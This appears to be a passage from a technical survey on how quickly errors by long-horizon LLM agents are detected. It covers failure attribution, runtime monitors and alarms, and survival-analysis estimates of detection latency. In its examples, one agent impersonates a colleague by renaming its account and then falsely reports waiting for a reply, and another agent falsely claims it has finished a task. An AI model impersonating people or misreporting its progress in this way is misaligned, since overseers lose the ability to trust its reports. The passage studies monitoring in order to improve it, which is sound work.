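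An example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows why it can be hard to decide when an error began. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the start of the error at the decision to rename the account, but it could also have begun with the message to the wrong person.

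One study examined 95 failed runs and recorded the earliest deviation that led to each failure. The median deviation occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the deviation and the final symptom was 67% of the run. In an existing dataset, people had marked each run's "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The earliest deviation came before the decisive step in 37 of the 88 runs where the two could be compared.

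Part of the difference comes from the annotation rules for that dataset, described in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Annotators first chose the agent most responsible for the failure and then one of that agent's steps, even when no agent had made an obvious mistake. They discussed and voted on uncertain cases.

In 72% of the 95 runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed. An agent, tool or other check flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. These figures cover only failed runs, so they leave out errors that an agent caught and repaired. Claude annotated the runs, so the exact steps are less certain than they would be if people had checked the labels.

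*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had better ground truth because its long computer tasks had a known correct value at every step, and people verified the root cause of each of 619 failures by six agents. The root cause was the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which the task was still solvable. In 78.1% of failures, the error became visible at least three steps after the root cause, and the median delay was 17 steps. In one run, Kimi-K3 failed to open a food-order history at step 3, but the error became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

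This delay differs from detection latency. A checker with the correct values could raise an alarm at the root cause, while one that relies on visible signs can't raise it until they appear and may still miss them. Agents that took over the erroneous runs without a warning noticed the error in at most 44.0% of cases.

People can agree well on the critical step in short runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) covers 486 failed runs. Its annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for programming runs, which averaged 120.

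Models are less reliable at identifying the step where a failure began, particularly for early errors. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that, in runs of a system called Magentic-One, models identified the correct step for 52% of failures that began in the last third of the run, but only 8% of those that began in the first third. For two other systems, accuracy was fairly stable across the run.

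*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) tested a model judge on 16 failures. The judge was wrong about all six that occurred inside a script, where it could not see them, and about three of the ten visible ones.

High accuracy can also come from the way people label the data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replaying the run, this rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on the rule.

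When a model estimates where an error began, the latency measurement depends on how far off the estimate is as well as how often it is wrong. Suppose an error begins at step 5 and the alarm comes at step 40, a latency of 35 steps. A model that places the start at step 30 gives a latency of 10, while a model that is off by one step changes the latency by only one step. Step accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the chance of naming exactly the right step, counts both as equally wrong. A method that names the right agent but the wrong step may be useful for debugging but gives the wrong latency.

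### Alarms during a run

At each turn, a monitor watching an agent must either raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) examined this choice on several benchmarks and found that few turns were highly relevant to the final failure and that these tended to come late. Earlier alarms therefore rest on weaker evidence and are likely to be false more often.

Many studies of early alarms measure the savings from stopping bad runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one monitor that reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% with a false alarm rate of 5%, and another that saved 13% to 26% of steps. These savings do not measure how long after an error the alarm came, or whether there was an error at all. A monitor that recognises difficult tasks can predict failure at the first step, before the agent has done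 anything wrong. One can test for this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) splits each failed run at the first critical error that the agent does not correct. This label could also be used to measure detection delay, which is the time from that error to an alarm that follows it. Alarms raised before the error only predict failure.

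*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports both delay and coverage. One check compared each tool result with the forms of output the tool can produce. It caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey corrupted the information given to the agent, and 215 of the 218 alarms came within one step. C(1) was therefore about 45%, and waiting longer would have added almost nothing. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs.

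Dubey also tested sending the agent back to its last fact-gathering step to try again when the monitoring system raised an alarm. This rescued 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% in a control that only resampled. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%.

### Errors that nobody has found yet

An error still undetected when a study ends has no recorded detection time. Statisticians call its latency censored, meaning they know only that it exceeds the time observed. Arlat and colleagues point out that such an error might be detected later or never, and that the data are not enough to tell which.

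In this invented example, ten dangerous errors begin at different times during a ten-day trial. The agent's log records when each one began, and a complete review at the end finds those the checker missed.

- Caught by the checker after 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7 days
- Still undetected at the end, after 3, 5, 10, 10 and 10 days

The five detected errors took three days to catch on average, but this leaves out the slowest cases. Including each undetected error at the time observed so far raises the average to 5.3 days. Dividing the total time for all ten errors by the number caught, the usual method when detection times follow an exponential distribution, gives 10.6 days. Arlat and colleagues considered all three estimates and called the first optimistic, but used it because some failures may never be detected, which makes the bias of the other two unclear.

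The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of errors still undetected over time, without assigning detection times to errors the checker has not caught. Each time the checker catches an error, the method multiplies the current share by the fraction of the remaining errors that were not caught. Errors stop counting as remaining when their observation ends.

| Day | Errors still under observation | Caught that day | Share still undetected | C(τ) |
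|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 70% × 5/6 = 58% | 42% |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 58% × 3/4 = 44% | 56% |

By day 4, only six errors remain because observation of one ended after three days. The estimated median latency is seven days, compared with two days for the caught errors alone. With so few errors, the curve is very uncertain, and a 95% interval for the 56% runs from about 27% to 88%. The curve also gives no estimate beyond day 10.

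The method assumes that the checker would have caught errors with short observation times at the same pace as the others. This would be false if, for example, the company installed a new model halfway through the trial that made errors that were harder to catch.

Without the final review, C(2) would appear to be 60% instead of 30%. A random audit of the passed outputs could replace the review if the number of errors it finds is scaled up, as in the refund shop's audit.

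Without a log, audit dates give only a range for when an error began. Suppose a weekly audit finds a record correct on 1 June and wrong on 8 June. The error is between zero and seven days old. Using the midpoint, 3.5 days, makes the same assumption as the T/2 rule, but some survival methods work directly with ranges. If the audit sometimes misses errors, the record may already have been wrong on 1 June, and the error could be more than a week old.
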